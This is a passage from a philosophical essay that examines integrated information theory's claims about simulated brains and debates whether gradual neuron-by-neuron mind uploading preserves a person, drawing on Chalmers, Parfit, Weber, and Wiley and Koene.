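Researchers then show the twin a scan of his head, which reveals that his neurons are inactive and that a digital simulation produces everything he says. The twin can doubt the scan, admit that he is not conscious, or give up the view that digital simulations feel nothing. Shanahan sets aside the first response because the scan is accurate. He thinks the second is very unlikely, because Tononi and Koch's paper describes consciousness as "the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and whatever leads Tononi to say this leads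 the twin to say it too. That leaves the third response, and the real Tononi could keep his theory only by telling the twin that he is a zombie.

The twin's change of mind is no evidence that he is conscious, since he would say the same things either way. The story is more useful for asking what the real Tononi would conclude from such a scan of his own head. If he is more certain that he is conscious than that his theory is true, he should conclude that the theory is false. The twin reasons the same way, from what seem to him the same facts, and according to IIT he gets the wrong answer. A theory can be true even if someone in an unlucky position would reasonably reject it. But Tononi cannot rule out being in that position by reflecting on his experience, because the twin reflects in the same words and reaches the same verdict.

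### Torture and the 10,000 dollars

Shanahan next supposes that the procedure is reversible. Researchers turn Tononi into his twin, torture the twin, and then restore the neurons, updating their connections to match what the simulation learned. The twin screams and begs for mercy during the torture. IIT implies that the twin feels no pain, but the restored Tononi remembers agony and complains.

When the researchers explain that he was only a simulation at the time, Tononi can defend his theory by saying that his memories are deceiving him, and that having such memories is horrible enough to justify the complaint. So the researchers offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the twin's memory of the torture before they restore the neurons. If IIT is right, he would get the money without feeling any pain or falsely remembering it. Shanahan suggests that nobody would agree,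 however committed to the theory or short of money.

He is probably right about that, but someone who believes IIT could still refuse. If Tononi is 95 percent sure of the theory, he faces a 5 percent chance of real torture. If he weighs risks in proportion to their probability, $10,000 is enough only if he would accept certain torture, later forgotten, for $200,000. The offer tests how confident people are in IIT, and few are confident enough in any theory of consciousness to take such a bet.

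A comparison with anaesthesia helps explain the refusal. Patients let surgeons cut them open because a great many earlier patients have woken up and reported no pain. The first round of Shanahan's experiment produces the opposite testimony, and it comes from a healthy adult with an ordinary living brain, the sort of witness IIT's supporters rely on when they test their theory. They would have to trust his reports about the present but not his memories of the time on the computer.

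### Whether Φ has anything to do with claims to be conscious

Shanahan thinks that if people know they are conscious, their consciousness must help cause them to say so. According to IIT, Tononi is conscious because his brain has high Φ. Shanahan can imagine a machine in which high Φ would play this causal role. It would measure the Φ of any system it examined, including itself, and report that its own was high. If engineers rebuilt it digitally with low Φ, it would correctly report that it was not conscious. Human brains don't work this way. Tononi did not calculate his Φ before declaring himself conscious, and his low-Φ twin makes the same declaration through a matching chain of causes. Shanahan concludes that Φ is "nowhere implicated" in what either says.

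Supporters of IIT can dispute part of this, because Φ summarizes the causal structure of a set of neurons that help produce Tononi's speech. Koch went further, telling Nautilus that his consciousness, not his brain, makes his decisions. On this account, a conscious structure causes Tononi's words but not his twin's. Shanahan's main point still holds, though, because Tononi would have said the same thing if his Φ had been negligible, so a listener learns nothing about his Φ from hearing him say it.

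Shanahan allows that functionalism can have metaphysical pretensions too, and instead of endorsing it, he would prefer both sides to ask only when people are willing to call something conscious. Functionalism has much the same trouble with self-knowledge as IIT, since nobody checks their functional organization before claiming to be conscious. And if experience is something more than that organization, as Chalmers thinks, a zombie in a world with different laws would make the same claims for the same physical reasons. The problem is more pressing for IIT because Chalmers's zombies could not exist under our laws of nature, whereas IIT implies that engineers could build one. Its supporters therefore cannot dismiss Twin Tononi as merely conceivable.

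### Being and doing

IIT's main reply is that consciousness depends on what a system is, while behaviour shows only what it does. *What we are is more than what we do* gives the example of a person and a camera that can both locate a single dot on a blank screen and point at it. The person also experiences an extended space full of locations, some inside others and some side by side. If nothing in the camera could account for an experience with that structure, its success in finding the dot is irrelevant to whether it is conscious.

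The camera example shows that a machine can share one human ability without the experience that goes with it. Functionalists like Chalmers already accept this, because the camera's internal organization is nothing like that of a visual cortex. But Dave's computer keeps track of every neuron it has replaced, so the example gives these functionalists no new reason to doubt that he still sees.

The same paper says that real goals and intentions must be meaningful to the system that has them. This suggests a reply about Twin Tononi. If he has no inner life, perhaps he never judges that he is conscious and so is not mistaken about it. The reply works less well for Joe, because he can still think, and the neurons he uses to think about colour may stay in his complex long after his colour neurons have left it. A supporter of IIT can say that Joe's words depend on the signals reaching the rest of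 his brain, that his experience depends on the structure of his complex, and that the computer has separated the two. This explains how Joe could be wrong, but it doesn't answer Chalmers's complaint that such an error would be strange. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, call the result a radical dissociation between experience and cognition, and urge IIT's supporters to pay more attention to how people access their own experience.

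Supporters could also say that strangeness is no objection. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a big enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, Tononi accepted the consequence and argued that a fundamental theory can overrule common sense. Koch made a similar point to Carroll, recalling that people once thought a round Earth was absurd because anyone on the far side would fall off.

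Moon and Pae have two answers. First, a theory must be well established to override common sense, and they do not think IIT is. Second, IIT itself rests on intuitions, since its axioms are supposed to be obvious to anyone who reflects on their experience. The second answer is harder to dismiss in the case of Twin Tononi, who would also reflect, write down the same axioms and derive a theory on which he has no experience to reflect on. Tononi can reply that he has the experience and his twin doesn't, but this again appeals to the containment view of introspection.

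Moon and Pae also object that if a system without experience could do everything we do, it is mysterious why experience evolved. IIT's supporters have a better answer here, because evolution has to build brains from limited materials, and integrated brain circuits may need less material to produce complex behaviour. Koch describes an experiment in which researchers ran simulated creatures with initially random brain connections through mazes, bred from the best and repeated this thousands of times. The creatures evolved high Φ. If something similar happened in animals, complex behaviour would come with experience in nature, even though an engineer could build a system that had the behaviour without the experience.

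### What tests on people can show

Albantakis (2025) states in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that theories of consciousness can be validated only in healthy adults who can report their experiences. Koch and Marshall and colleagues agree, and propose to test IIT in people first and then apply it to animals, patients and machines. On this approach, the reports of a half-digital patient like Dave do not count as evidence about his experience until a tested theory implies that they should.

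This rule is less arbitrary than it may sound, because people already consider where a report comes from before they believe it. Nobody thinks a recording of someone groaning is in pain, for example. But the approach works only if the tests on people support the part of IIT that applies to uploads, and most of the evidence so far does not bear on that part.

IIT's supporters cite the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience. Its circuits are modular and mostly feed-forward, so they integrate little information. They also cite seizures, in which neurons fire together so uniformly that the brain has few distinct states available. Their most practical success is a test for unresponsive patients. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex in people who are awake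 or dreaming and simple in people under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. Marshall and colleagues call the resulting index the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness.

A functionalist can accept all of this, because the functioning of a human brain changes along with its causal structure. Cerullo suggests that the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience because its function is to coordinate movement. He also made up a rival theory, in which consciousness is the amount of information circulating in loops, to show how easily one can match IIT's predictions about the cerebellum and split-brain patients. He doesn't believe the rival theory, but he argues that results which fit both theories cannot be strong evidence for either.

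Albantakis cites other writers' distinction between "weak" IIT, which looks for measurable signs of integrated information in the brain, and "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the cause-effect structure of a complex. The pulse test belongs with the weak version. Only the strong version implies that Dave loses his headache when a computer takes over. She acknowledges that critics have questioned whether anyone can test the strong version, and replies that small model networks can connect it to things researchers can observe. For instance, the theory implies that changing the connections inside the main complex changes experience even if activity stays the same, and that silent neurons that are able to fire contribute to experience. Researchers are testing the second prediction.

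That prediction shows the difficulty. A disabled neuron sends no signals, and neither does a healthy one that happens to be silent. Unless disabling it has side effects, the rest of the brain carries on as before, and the person should give the same report at that moment. IIT could still do better than its rivals at predicting which changes people report, which would be a good reason to take it seriously. But its supporters could not produce a report of the kind Dave's case calls for, in which someone's experience changes and the signals do not.

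The best-known test of IIT so far concerned where in the brain consciousness arises. Fourteen laboratories compared IIT, which places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex, with global neuronal workspace theory, which places it mainly at the front. Koch told Nautilus that two of the three experiments clearly supported the back. He told Carroll that participants at a 2023 meeting agreed that neither theory was entirely correct. That year, 124 scientists signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because they thought it untestable. Koch dismissed the charge, and the experiments do show that some of the theory's predictions can fail. But even with clear evidence that consciousness arises at the back of the brain, Dave would not know what happens when a computer does that region's work.

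### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Doerig and colleagues used the gap between experience and behaviour to argue that IIT is not scientific. Their argument depends on the fact that a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without feedback that gives the same outputs. *The unfolding argument* (2019), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, notes that they also target recurrent processing theory, which, like IIT, ties consciousness to feedback in the brain.

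A simple example is a lamp with a button that switches it between on and off. One design uses a memory unit that feeds its last state back into itself. Another uses a long chain of units that pass along a record of every press since the start, and the lamp is on whenever the total number of presses is odd.

| Second | Button | Memory unit with feedback | Presses recorded in the chain | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
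| 1 | Pressed | Off, then on | 1 | On |
| 2 | Not pressed | Stays on | 1 | On |
| 3 | Pressed | On, then off | 2 | Off |
| 4 | Pressed | Off, then on | 3 | On |

Nobody watching the lamp could tell which design was inside. But the chain needs one unit for every second of memory, or 3,600 for an hour. Because signals pass along it in only one direction, it has no integrated information under IIT, however long it is.

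Now suppose researchers unfold a whole brain. The unfolded twin would answer every question in every experiment as the original did, but IIT implies that the twin has no experience. If the researchers believe the twin's reports, they have to conclude that IIT is false. If they don't, it is unclear why they should believe the same reports from the original, and without reports they can't test the theory.

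Unlike Dave, the unfolded twin is not a functional isomorph in Chalmers's sense, because it matches the original only in inputs and outputs and has different parts arranged in a different way. Chalmers could therefore agree with IIT that it feels nothing. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feed-forward systems that come closer to being isomorphs and are no larger than the originals. Each overall state of one system corresponds to exactly one overall state of the other, although the individual units behave differently, as they do in the coin counters that Albantakis and colleagues compare. The paper argues that a theory should treat such pairs alike to avoid zombies. It also slightly weakens the evolutionary reply, because feedback saves no parts in these cases, though it accepts that feedback is often the more efficient design.

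### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel later generalized the unfolding argument. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, restates their version. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare two things:

- what the theory predicts about a subject's experience, given data about the subject's internal workings
- what the researchers infer about that experience, usually from what the subject says and does.

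If someone replaces the subject with a system that behaves identically but works differently inside, the inference from behaviour to experience stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and if such a replacement is available for every subject, the theory fails everywhere. Hoel counts this as a refutation before anyone has run an experiment. Basing the theory's predictions on behaviour alone avoids this problem, but then prediction and inference can never disagree, and the theory is trivial.

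Hoel's 2026 paper extends the dilemma to functionalism. Any function that a computer can calculate has a shortest program, even if nobody can find it. If a functionalist theory ties experience to some detail of the program a brain is running, Hoel replaces that program with the shortest one that has the same inputs and outputs. If this changes the theory's prediction, the theory is refuted in the same way as IIT. If the prediction would never change, the details of the original program are irrelevant and the theory is really about behaviour.

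Chalmers's principle is therefore in no better position than IIT, because it too makes consciousness depend on something behaviour does not reveal, namely internal organization. Someone who rejects IIT for that reason can't then use the fading qualia argument to defend a functionalism based on internal organization. The objection gives no reason to prefer Chalmers's view, although this doesn't answer his complaint about Joe.

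Supporters of IIT have answered that the critics demand too much. In *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem*, Francesco Ellia argues that the unfolding argument assumes a radical functionalism unsuitable for clinical work, and a notion of science too strict to be useful. The clinical point has some force, because researchers who looked only at outward behaviour would miss some conscious patients. Koch says that about a quarter of patients who seem entirely unresponsive are conscious. Doctors can ask such a patient to imagine playing football, then to rest, and watch activity in the motor cortex rise and fall.

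However, a patient who imagines football on request is still answering a question. The magnetic pulse test requires no answer, but it would not settle Dave's case either. The pulse would act on his living neurons, and the computer would respond only if engineers had programmed it to. Because the electrodes on his scalp would detect activity only from living tissue, a lower score might reflect either less experience or just less tissue to measure.

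Another reply appeals to learning. Hoel reports that O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues have shown that a fixed feed-forward network cannot substitute for a network with feedback that keeps changing as it learns. He concludes that a theory that ties consciousness to continual learning can avoid both sides of his dilemma. This may protect a theory from the unfolded twin, but it doesn't help IIT with Dave, because Dave's computer has to learn just as his neurons would have, and IIT still implies that his experience disappears.

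The strongest defence of IIT is Albantakis's rule that researchers should rely on reports only from healthy human beings. Under this rule, swapping in an unfolded twin does not produce a counterexample, because the twin's reports are not admissible. This protects IIT from refutation, but it also means that reports can never confirm the theory where it disagrees with functionalism. Anyone considering an upload would have to trust IIT based on its record in living brains.

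### The dispute over units

By 2026 some functionalists had moved closer to IIT. Kanai and Ma agree with IIT's supporters that consciousness must depend on a system's own causal organization, not on how an observer describes it. They also deny that behaving like a brain is enough to make a lookup table or an unfolded network conscious. But they reject the conclusion that a computer simulation must lack the experience of the brain it simulates, and they trace this disagreement to two assumptions.

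IIT's supporters begin their analysis of a computer with its hardware components. Kanai and Ma reply that this choice of units may itself be imposed from outside the computer, since it is engineers who think of a computer as a collection of gates and registers. A more natural unit might be a mixture of many hardware variables. They have in mind a wider range of units than the groupings Marshall and colleagues tried, but they do not say which units are right.

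The other assumption is exclusion, which allows a physical system to be conscious at only one level of detail. Without it, Dave's computer might contain many tiny complexes at the level of its transistors and also have Dave's headache at a coarser level. Kanai and Ma argue that what IIT implies about simulations depends on exclusion, but they do not argue that exclusion is false. IIT's supporters derive exclusion from the definite borders of each experience. But a person whose experience has definite borders could not tell by introspection whether a larger or smaller part of the same brain had its own experience. Dave's reports would not help, because he would describe a single headache with definite borders whether or not exclusion was true.

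## Whether gradual uploading would preserve the person

A conscious upload with a headache exactly like Dave's might still be a different person. As Chalmers (2014) observes in *Mind Uploading*, a twin who matched him molecule for molecule would have experiences exactly like his, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

### Chalmers's argument from small steps

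The right organization is therefore not enough to make an upload Dave, but the way the upload came about might be enough. In the same chapter, an excerpt from his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain every month with a silicon circuit that does the same work. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left.

1. In every month, the patient at the end is the same person as the patient at the start.
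2. If that is so, the patient after 100 months is the same person as Dave.
3. So the patient after 100 months is Dave.

Replacing 1 percent of a brain is a small change by medical standards. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Wiley and Koene (2015) point out in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that doctors and relatives then say the patient survived, and nobody speaks of partial survival. If 1 percent still seems too much, the surgeons can replace less at each step, down to one neuron at a time. An opponent would then have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, in which case the ordinary death of neurons may do so too.

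An opponent could also say that survival comes in degrees, so that the patient is mostly the same person as the month before but is less and less Dave as the months pass. Chalmers sees no reason to accept this, and thinks it would raise the worry that the normal replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too.

He considers the argument stronger if Dave stays awake throughout:

1. Replacing a neuron, or a small group of them, does not interrupt the continuity of consciousness from one moment to the next.
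2. If consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout the procedure.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness from start to finish.
4. If there is a single stream from start to finish, the original person survives.

This version depends on Dave's experience not fading. If it faded gradually to nothing, as a piano note does, no single replacement would interrupt it, yet nobody would be conscious at the end. The first premise must therefore mean that Dave is still fully conscious after each replacement, which is what the fading qualia argument was meant to show. The monthly version also depends on experience not fading, though less obviously, because Chalmers thinks that a person who lost the capacity for consciousness would arguably no longer exist. Neither version should therefore reassure anyone who doubts the fading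 qualia argument that they would survive gradual uploading.

Chalmers says only that he is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and that it is the safest kind of uploading. He would hesitate to have his brain scanned and destroyed.

### Parfit's spectra and Unger's condition

Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* strongly influenced Chalmers's discussion, tested theories of identity on series of imaginary operations. In his physical spectrum, scientists replace some proportion of a person's cells with exact duplicates, from almost none to all, and leave the person's psychology unchanged. In his psychological spectrum, they leave the cells in place and replace more and more of the person's memories and character with someone else's. A third spectrum combines the two, and at its far end the scientists have destroyed Parfit and made a replica of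 the young Greta Garbo.

Parfit thought that in the middle of such a range, the question of whether the resulting person would be him was *empty*. Someone who knew how many cells and memories had changed would learn nothing more by calling the result "Parfit" or "someone else." Chalmers's surgeons avoid the middle because each month's operation falls at the near end of the physical spectrum, where hardly anyone doubts that the patient survives.

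Whether a continuing stream of consciousness is enough for survival is harder to test. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame present a case, which Parfit took from Bernard Williams, in which a surgeon causes a patient great pain while flipping switches that give the patient Napoleon's memories and character. It seems the patient would still be in pain at the end. If so, a person can survive the loss of their whole psychology, and perhaps the continuing pain makes them the same person. But the patient also keeps the same brain, so the case supports a physical theory of survival just as well. Gradual uploading would separate the two explanations, because the stream continues while the brain gradually disappears, but people disagree about that case.

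In his 1990 book *Identity, Consciousness and Value*, Peter Unger argued that people survive only if something physical continuously realizes their core psychology, meaning basic capacities, such as reasoning and self-awareness, that nearly everyone has. Gradual replacement seems to satisfy this condition. At every moment, a working system of neurons, chips or both gives Dave the capacity to reason, provided each new part joins the system before too many old ones leave. Scan-and-copy uploading doesn't satisfy it, because for a while there is only a recording, which cannot reason. So someone who thinks survival requires physical continuity could accept gradual uploading, unless they also thought that the physical thing had to stay alive or keep some of its original matter.

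### What theories of personal identity conclude

According to biological theories, people are living organisms or living brains. Chalmers expects supporters of these theories to reject uploading, but the two versions differ on whether Dave survives gradual replacement. Weber notes in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that if Dave is the whole organism, he can survive the loss of his brain tissue as long as the rest of him stays alive. This assumes that a body still counts as a living organism when chips control its breathing. Dave would then survive even if the chips produced no conscious experience, though he was hoping to remain conscious. If Dave is a living brain, he dies during the replacement, once too little living tissue remains.

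On psychological theories, a person survives only if their memories, character and other mental states continue, with earlier states causing later ones. Weber distinguishes a narrow version, in which the causes must run through mental hardware that continues to exist, from a wide version, in which any cause is enough, including a scan. Either version can allow Dave to survive gradual replacement. A psychological theorist also has to decide whether memory and character require experience. If they depend only on functional organization, a zombie upload has them too, and the theory implies that Dave has survived as a zombie.

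According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later candidate continues them most closely, if any does so closely enough. Ordinary gradual replacement leaves only one candidate, so on this view Dave survives.

The table assumes that silicon can be conscious and that nobody keeps the original tissue. Some entries are the verdicts of Chalmers or Weber, and others extend their reasoning.

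| What survival requires | Gradual replacement | Instant replacement inside the skull | Scan-and-copy that destroys the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living organism | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| The same living brain | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Psychology continuing in the same hardware | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Psychology continuing through any cause | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Being the closest continuer | Survives | Survives | Survives |

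No theory has majority support among philosophers. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 percent leaned towards a psychological view and 17 percent towards a biological one. The survey included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter, but none about uploading. Thirty-eight percent leaned towards calling teletransportation survival and 31 percent towards calling it death.

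### Years, hours and a millisecond

Suppose surgeons can replace Dave's 86 billion neurons at any speed, and the finished silicon brain is always the same. The last column below shows how much of the brain consists of chips installed less than a second earlier.

| Length of the procedure | Neurons replaced per second | Share of the brain less than a second old |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | About 330 | Less than 0.000001% |
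| 8 hours | About 3 million | About 0.0035% |
| 1 millisecond | All 86 billion at once, in effect | 100% |

Wiley and Koene calculate that even a slow procedure, running day and night for 100 days, would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second.

Chalmers sees no difference in principle between a procedure that takes years and one that takes hours, or between hours and minutes. If it takes seconds, he thinks the surgeons may be replacing such large pieces from moment to moment that the continuity of consciousness is less certain. Still, if Dave can survive a procedure that takes minutes, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes seconds or happens instantly.

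But only the slower procedures give the chips and neurons time to interact. In the eight-hour procedure, a chip that the surgeons install in the first hour exchanges signals with living neurons for about seven hours, and each affects what the other does. A single spike lasts about a millisecond, so in the fastest procedure the neurons are gone before any real exchange can happen. If survival depends on old and new parts working together, Dave has a reason to refuse the millisecond procedure but no reason to prefer the eight-year procedure to the eight-hour one.

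This also answers Wiley and Koene's suspicion that people call a change safe when it is too small for humans to notice. They raise it about distance, asking whether aliens of a different size would draw the line elsewhere, but it applies to time as well. Here the line depends on how fast the patient's own brain works, so a brain that ran a thousand times more slowly would need a procedure a thousand times longer.

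### The case that scan-and-copy is just as good

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading must either both preserve the person or both fail to. They compare gradual replacement with a special kind of scan-and-copy in which engineers use the scan to build a network of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom to the brain that replacement would have produced. Instant replacement links the two procedures:

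1. Scan-and-copy uploading differs from instant replacement only in how far the brain's functions move, and distance makes no difference to survival.
2. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in its rate, and rate makes no difference to survival.
3. So scan-and-copy uploading and gradual replacement do not differ in whether the person survives.

They point out that even a chip inside the skull sits 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's function always moves some distance. If moving it farther could kill Dave, there would have to be either an exact distance at which he stopped surviving or a range of distances over which the new brain housed, say, 30 percent of Dave and 70 percent of someone new. They find both ideas absurd, since the finished brains would differ only in location. They make the same argument about the rate of replacement, and add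 that a link between rate and survival would be undetectable, so the simpler theory is that there is no link.

They also add up the tiny jumps of all the neurons and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which makes a few metres across an operating theatre seem trivial. This sum is misleading, because if a million people in a crowd each take one step to the left, the crowd has moved one step. But their main claim about distance is plausible without it.

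Their emphasis on identical products is less persuasive. Chalmers's twin is also identical to him, atom for atom, but is not Chalmers. A brain's origin evidently matters, so one of two identical silicon brains could be Dave while the other is not.

Weber gives the best reply, which is that the rate of replacement matters. A tree can replace its leaves and eventually most of its cells and remain the same tree, but destroying and replacing all its cells in an instant would produce a new tree. He explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. A tree is there today largely because it was there yesterday. When surgeons add a few chips to Dave's brain, its next state is still mostly caused by parts that already belonged to it, and after a while the chips belong to it too. If they replace everything at once, the next state is caused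 entirely by new parts.

Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. The level of immanent causation is the share of established parts.

| Parts replaced per unit of time | New parts present at any time | Level of immanent causation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 | 30 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 100 | 0% |

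Weber does not say how long a chip would take to become an established part of a brain. If taking part in the brain's activity is what counts, a few seconds might be enough. He also accepts that there must be either an exact level of immanent causation below which Dave dies or a range in which it is indeterminate whether he survives. Wiley and Koene regard this as a serious drawback, but anyone who thinks that trees survive gradual but not sudden replacement must already accept a similar threshold or indeterminate range for trees. Parfit's combined spectrum supports the same conclusion, since each operation in it differs only trivially from the next, yet the one at the far end produces Garbo.

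*Mind Uploading*, a discussion of Wiley and Koene at Conscious Entities, similarly defends gradual replacement by comparing a person to a single playthrough of a computer game. New neurons join the game in progress, whereas a copy starts a separate, identical game. The comparison may undermine this distinction, because players often save a game on one machine and continue it on another, and they usually call it the same game.

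Scan-and-copy also interrupts consciousness, but the interruption alone can't make it fatal. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an operation, in use since the late 1950s, in which surgeons cool a patient's brain until all patterned activity between neurons stops, for up to an hour. Nobody thinks a different person wakes up. So survival does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness, although Chalmers needs only the claim that an unbroken stream is enough. The operation doesn't show that a person could survive scan-and-copy, because the patient's original brain remains, with its neurons and connections in place.

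Parfit would have questioned whether any of this should matter to Dave. He described a surgeon who replaces a defective brain with healthy duplicate parts, either a hundredth at a time or by removing all the old parts before inserting the new ones. He granted that the new parts join the old brain only in the first case, but he could not believe that the order of removals and insertions made the difference between recovery and something as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is psychological connection, whether or not it amounts to identity. On this view, even if Weber is right that Dave survives only the gradual procedure, that may not be a good reason to prefer it.

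Accepting Parfit's conclusion may weaken the reason for uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people can expect to survive uploading only if identity is nothing more than a pattern of psychological or physical facts, but that they have reason to care about surviving only if identity is something more. The argument overstates the problem for Dave, who might want someone with his memories and affections to finish his book and bring up his children, whether or not that person would be him.

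### If the surgeons keep the neurons

In *Mind uploading* (2014), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objects that a scan that leaves the original brain intact plainly produces a copy. He thinks that if the destructive version differs only in destroying the original, the patient has committed suicide. In a review for the IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher replies that Chalmers had already considered this argument and that it does not address gradual uploading, in which there is no second brain.

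Gradual replacement could still produce two candidates for being Dave. Hobbes imagined that as carpenters replaced the planks of the ship of Theseus, someone kept the old ones and built a second ship from them. Suppose Dave's surgeons freeze each neuron they remove, then reassemble them all in a donor's body. One candidate now has a silicon brain and Dave's body, and the other has Dave's original brain cells.

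If the replacement took 100 months, the reassembled brain would be incoherent, because each neuron's connections would suit Dave's life when it was removed, and the first and last removals would be eight years apart. The silicon patient would remember those years properly and has the better claim to be Dave. If the replacement took eight hours, the reassembled brain would be nearly coherent. If it took a millisecond, surgeons could lift the living brain out whole and put it in the donor, and most people would say that Dave had gone with it. The reassembled brain's claim to be Dave gets stronger as the replacement gets faster, which is another reason to doubt that speed is irrelevant.

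Closest-continuer theorists would have to weigh the two candidates, and Dave's survival as the silicon patient might depend on whether anyone ever reassembled his frozen neurons. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something so external. On Weber's account, the silicon patient has the continuous history, and the reassembled brain may be only a replica. He thinks nobody could bring back a crumbled statue by Michelangelo, even from the original matter. But frozen neurons are much better preserved than a crumbled statue, and a watch is still the same watch after a jeweller takes it apart and reassembles it.

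In 2012, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider raised the duplication problem in another way. They argued that if gradual uploading preserves a stream of consciousness, engineers could gradually upload one person to two places, and a person cannot be in both. Chalmers replied that building two such uploads isn't easy. A spare set of chips that never affects the brain is not part of Dave's stream, and if two sets both send signals to his remaining neurons, they are best regarded as parts of one system. But he accepted that engineers could eventually separate the sets into two brains, each with its own continuous history. One stream would then have led to two people, so his fourth premise needs the condition that the stream has not divided.

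Corabi and Schneider also objected that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between, and that gradual uploading faces this problem when the computer assembles the data at the end. Chalmers answered that some things can move this way, as when a university is moved to another town by decree. He added that his procedure has no such final moment, because Dave's location changes one neuron at a time. He is right about the lack of a final moment when neurons are replaced in the skull, but a procedure that collected data for months and then started a computer would be a slow form of scan-and-copy uploading.

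Cerullo proposes a theory that allows a person to continue along both branches, as long as each has the right psychological continuity. Wiley and Koene recommend it, and Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, rejects the common view that only the person with the original body continues the earlier identity. On this theory, the silicon patient and the reassembled one would both be continuations of Dave. But they can't both be identical to him in the ordinary sense, because they would then be identical to each other, and one might have a headache when the other does not. The theory's "branching identity" therefore looks much like Parfit's view that a person can survive as two successors without being identical to either.

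Wiley and Koene's own comparison is with a book, which remains one book however many copies are printed. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of that kind, in which case there could be as many instances of a person as copies of a book. But a novel does not get wet when a copy falls into the bath, and if Dave were like the novel, it is hard to see how a headache could be his.

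### The comparison with molecular turnover

People who defend gradual uploading often say that something like it already happens to everyone. Cells break down and replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, and nobody thinks this kills anyone. This argument is a good reply to someone who thinks survival requires keeping the same matter.

The brain's ordinary turnover of matter is a weaker defence of replacing whole neurons. Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, and the brain does not usually replace those that die. A neuron also keeps most of its original DNA, so some of its matter stays. Ordinary turnover therefore takes place inside lasting cells, whereas Dave's surgeons remove the cells themselves.

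The new molecules are also the same kinds as the old ones, and the neuron makes most of them itself. By Weber's standard this is an excellent case of immanent causation, because the existing cell produces its own next state. A chip, by contrast, is made in a factory and then added to the brain. Weber can accept this, since a car survives being fitted with new factory parts. A biological theorist can reply that a car is not alive, and that an organism persists by maintaining itself. Molecular turnover is an example of this self-maintenance, which the surgery gradually ends.

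### If the subject is a complex

Integrated information theory identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a complex in its present state. This determines who is conscious now, but not whether tomorrow's complex is the same subject as today's. The inferences below combine the theory with an added rule that a subject continues as long as each complex shares more than half of its units with the one before.

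In the earlier illustration with 100 neurons, a shared computer takes over Dave's brain one neuron at a time. Over the first 13 replacements, his complex shrinks from 100 neurons to 87, and by this rule he survives with a poorer experience. The 14th replacement splits the complex into two of 40 neurons each. Neither has more than half of the 87, so the original subject ceases to exist. At that point 86 neurons are still alive, and Dave's body still produces reports that all is well.

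Under other rules, Dave ends at a different point. If the subject follows the complex with the higher φs, Dave becomes the one who sees the game without a headache, and he lasts until the surgeons have replaced the vision neurons, by the 60th replacement at the latest. If subjects can branch, he continues as both complexes, and the second branch ends by the 100th replacement. Under every rule, nobody with Dave's experience remains at the end, so replacing his neurons slowly would not save him and would only prolong whatever experience he had left.

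The rule is probably too strict for ordinary life, because it implies that Dave would die every night if the main complex breaks up in deep sleep, as the theory's supporters think may happen. A looser rule could let a subject return when the same neurons form a large complex again. Someone who is asleep would then survive the night, but the looser rule would not save the patient, whose neurons the surgeons never put back.

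Replacing each neuron with its own chip could preserve the subject. If every chip meets the theory's conditions for being a unit and affects its neighbours as the original neuron did, the structure of the complex stays the same, and each complex shares all but one of its units with the one before. By the same rule, the subject persists to the end, although every unit has been replaced. If the chips don't meet the theory's conditions, the complex loses neurons as it did with the shared computer.

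Here the subject continues to exist because the old and new units overlap. Having the same structure would not be enough. If surgeons swapped every neuron for a suitable chip in a millisecond, the new complex would have the old one's structure but none of its units. The same would be true of an exact copy built across the room, so the structure gives no reason to call one of them Dave rather than the other.
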